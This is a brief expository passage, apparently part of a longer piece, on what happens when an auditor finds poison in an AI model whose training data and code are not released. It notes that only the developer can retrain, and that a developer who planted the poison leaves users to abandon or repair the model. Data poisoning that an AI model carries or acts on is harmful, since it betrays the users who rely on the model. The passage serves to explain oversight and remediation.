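Without the training data and code, outsiders also can't retrain the model. An auditor who finds poison can tell an honest developer, which can then retrain. If the developer planted the poison or has gone out of business, users would have to stop using the model or try to repair its weights.
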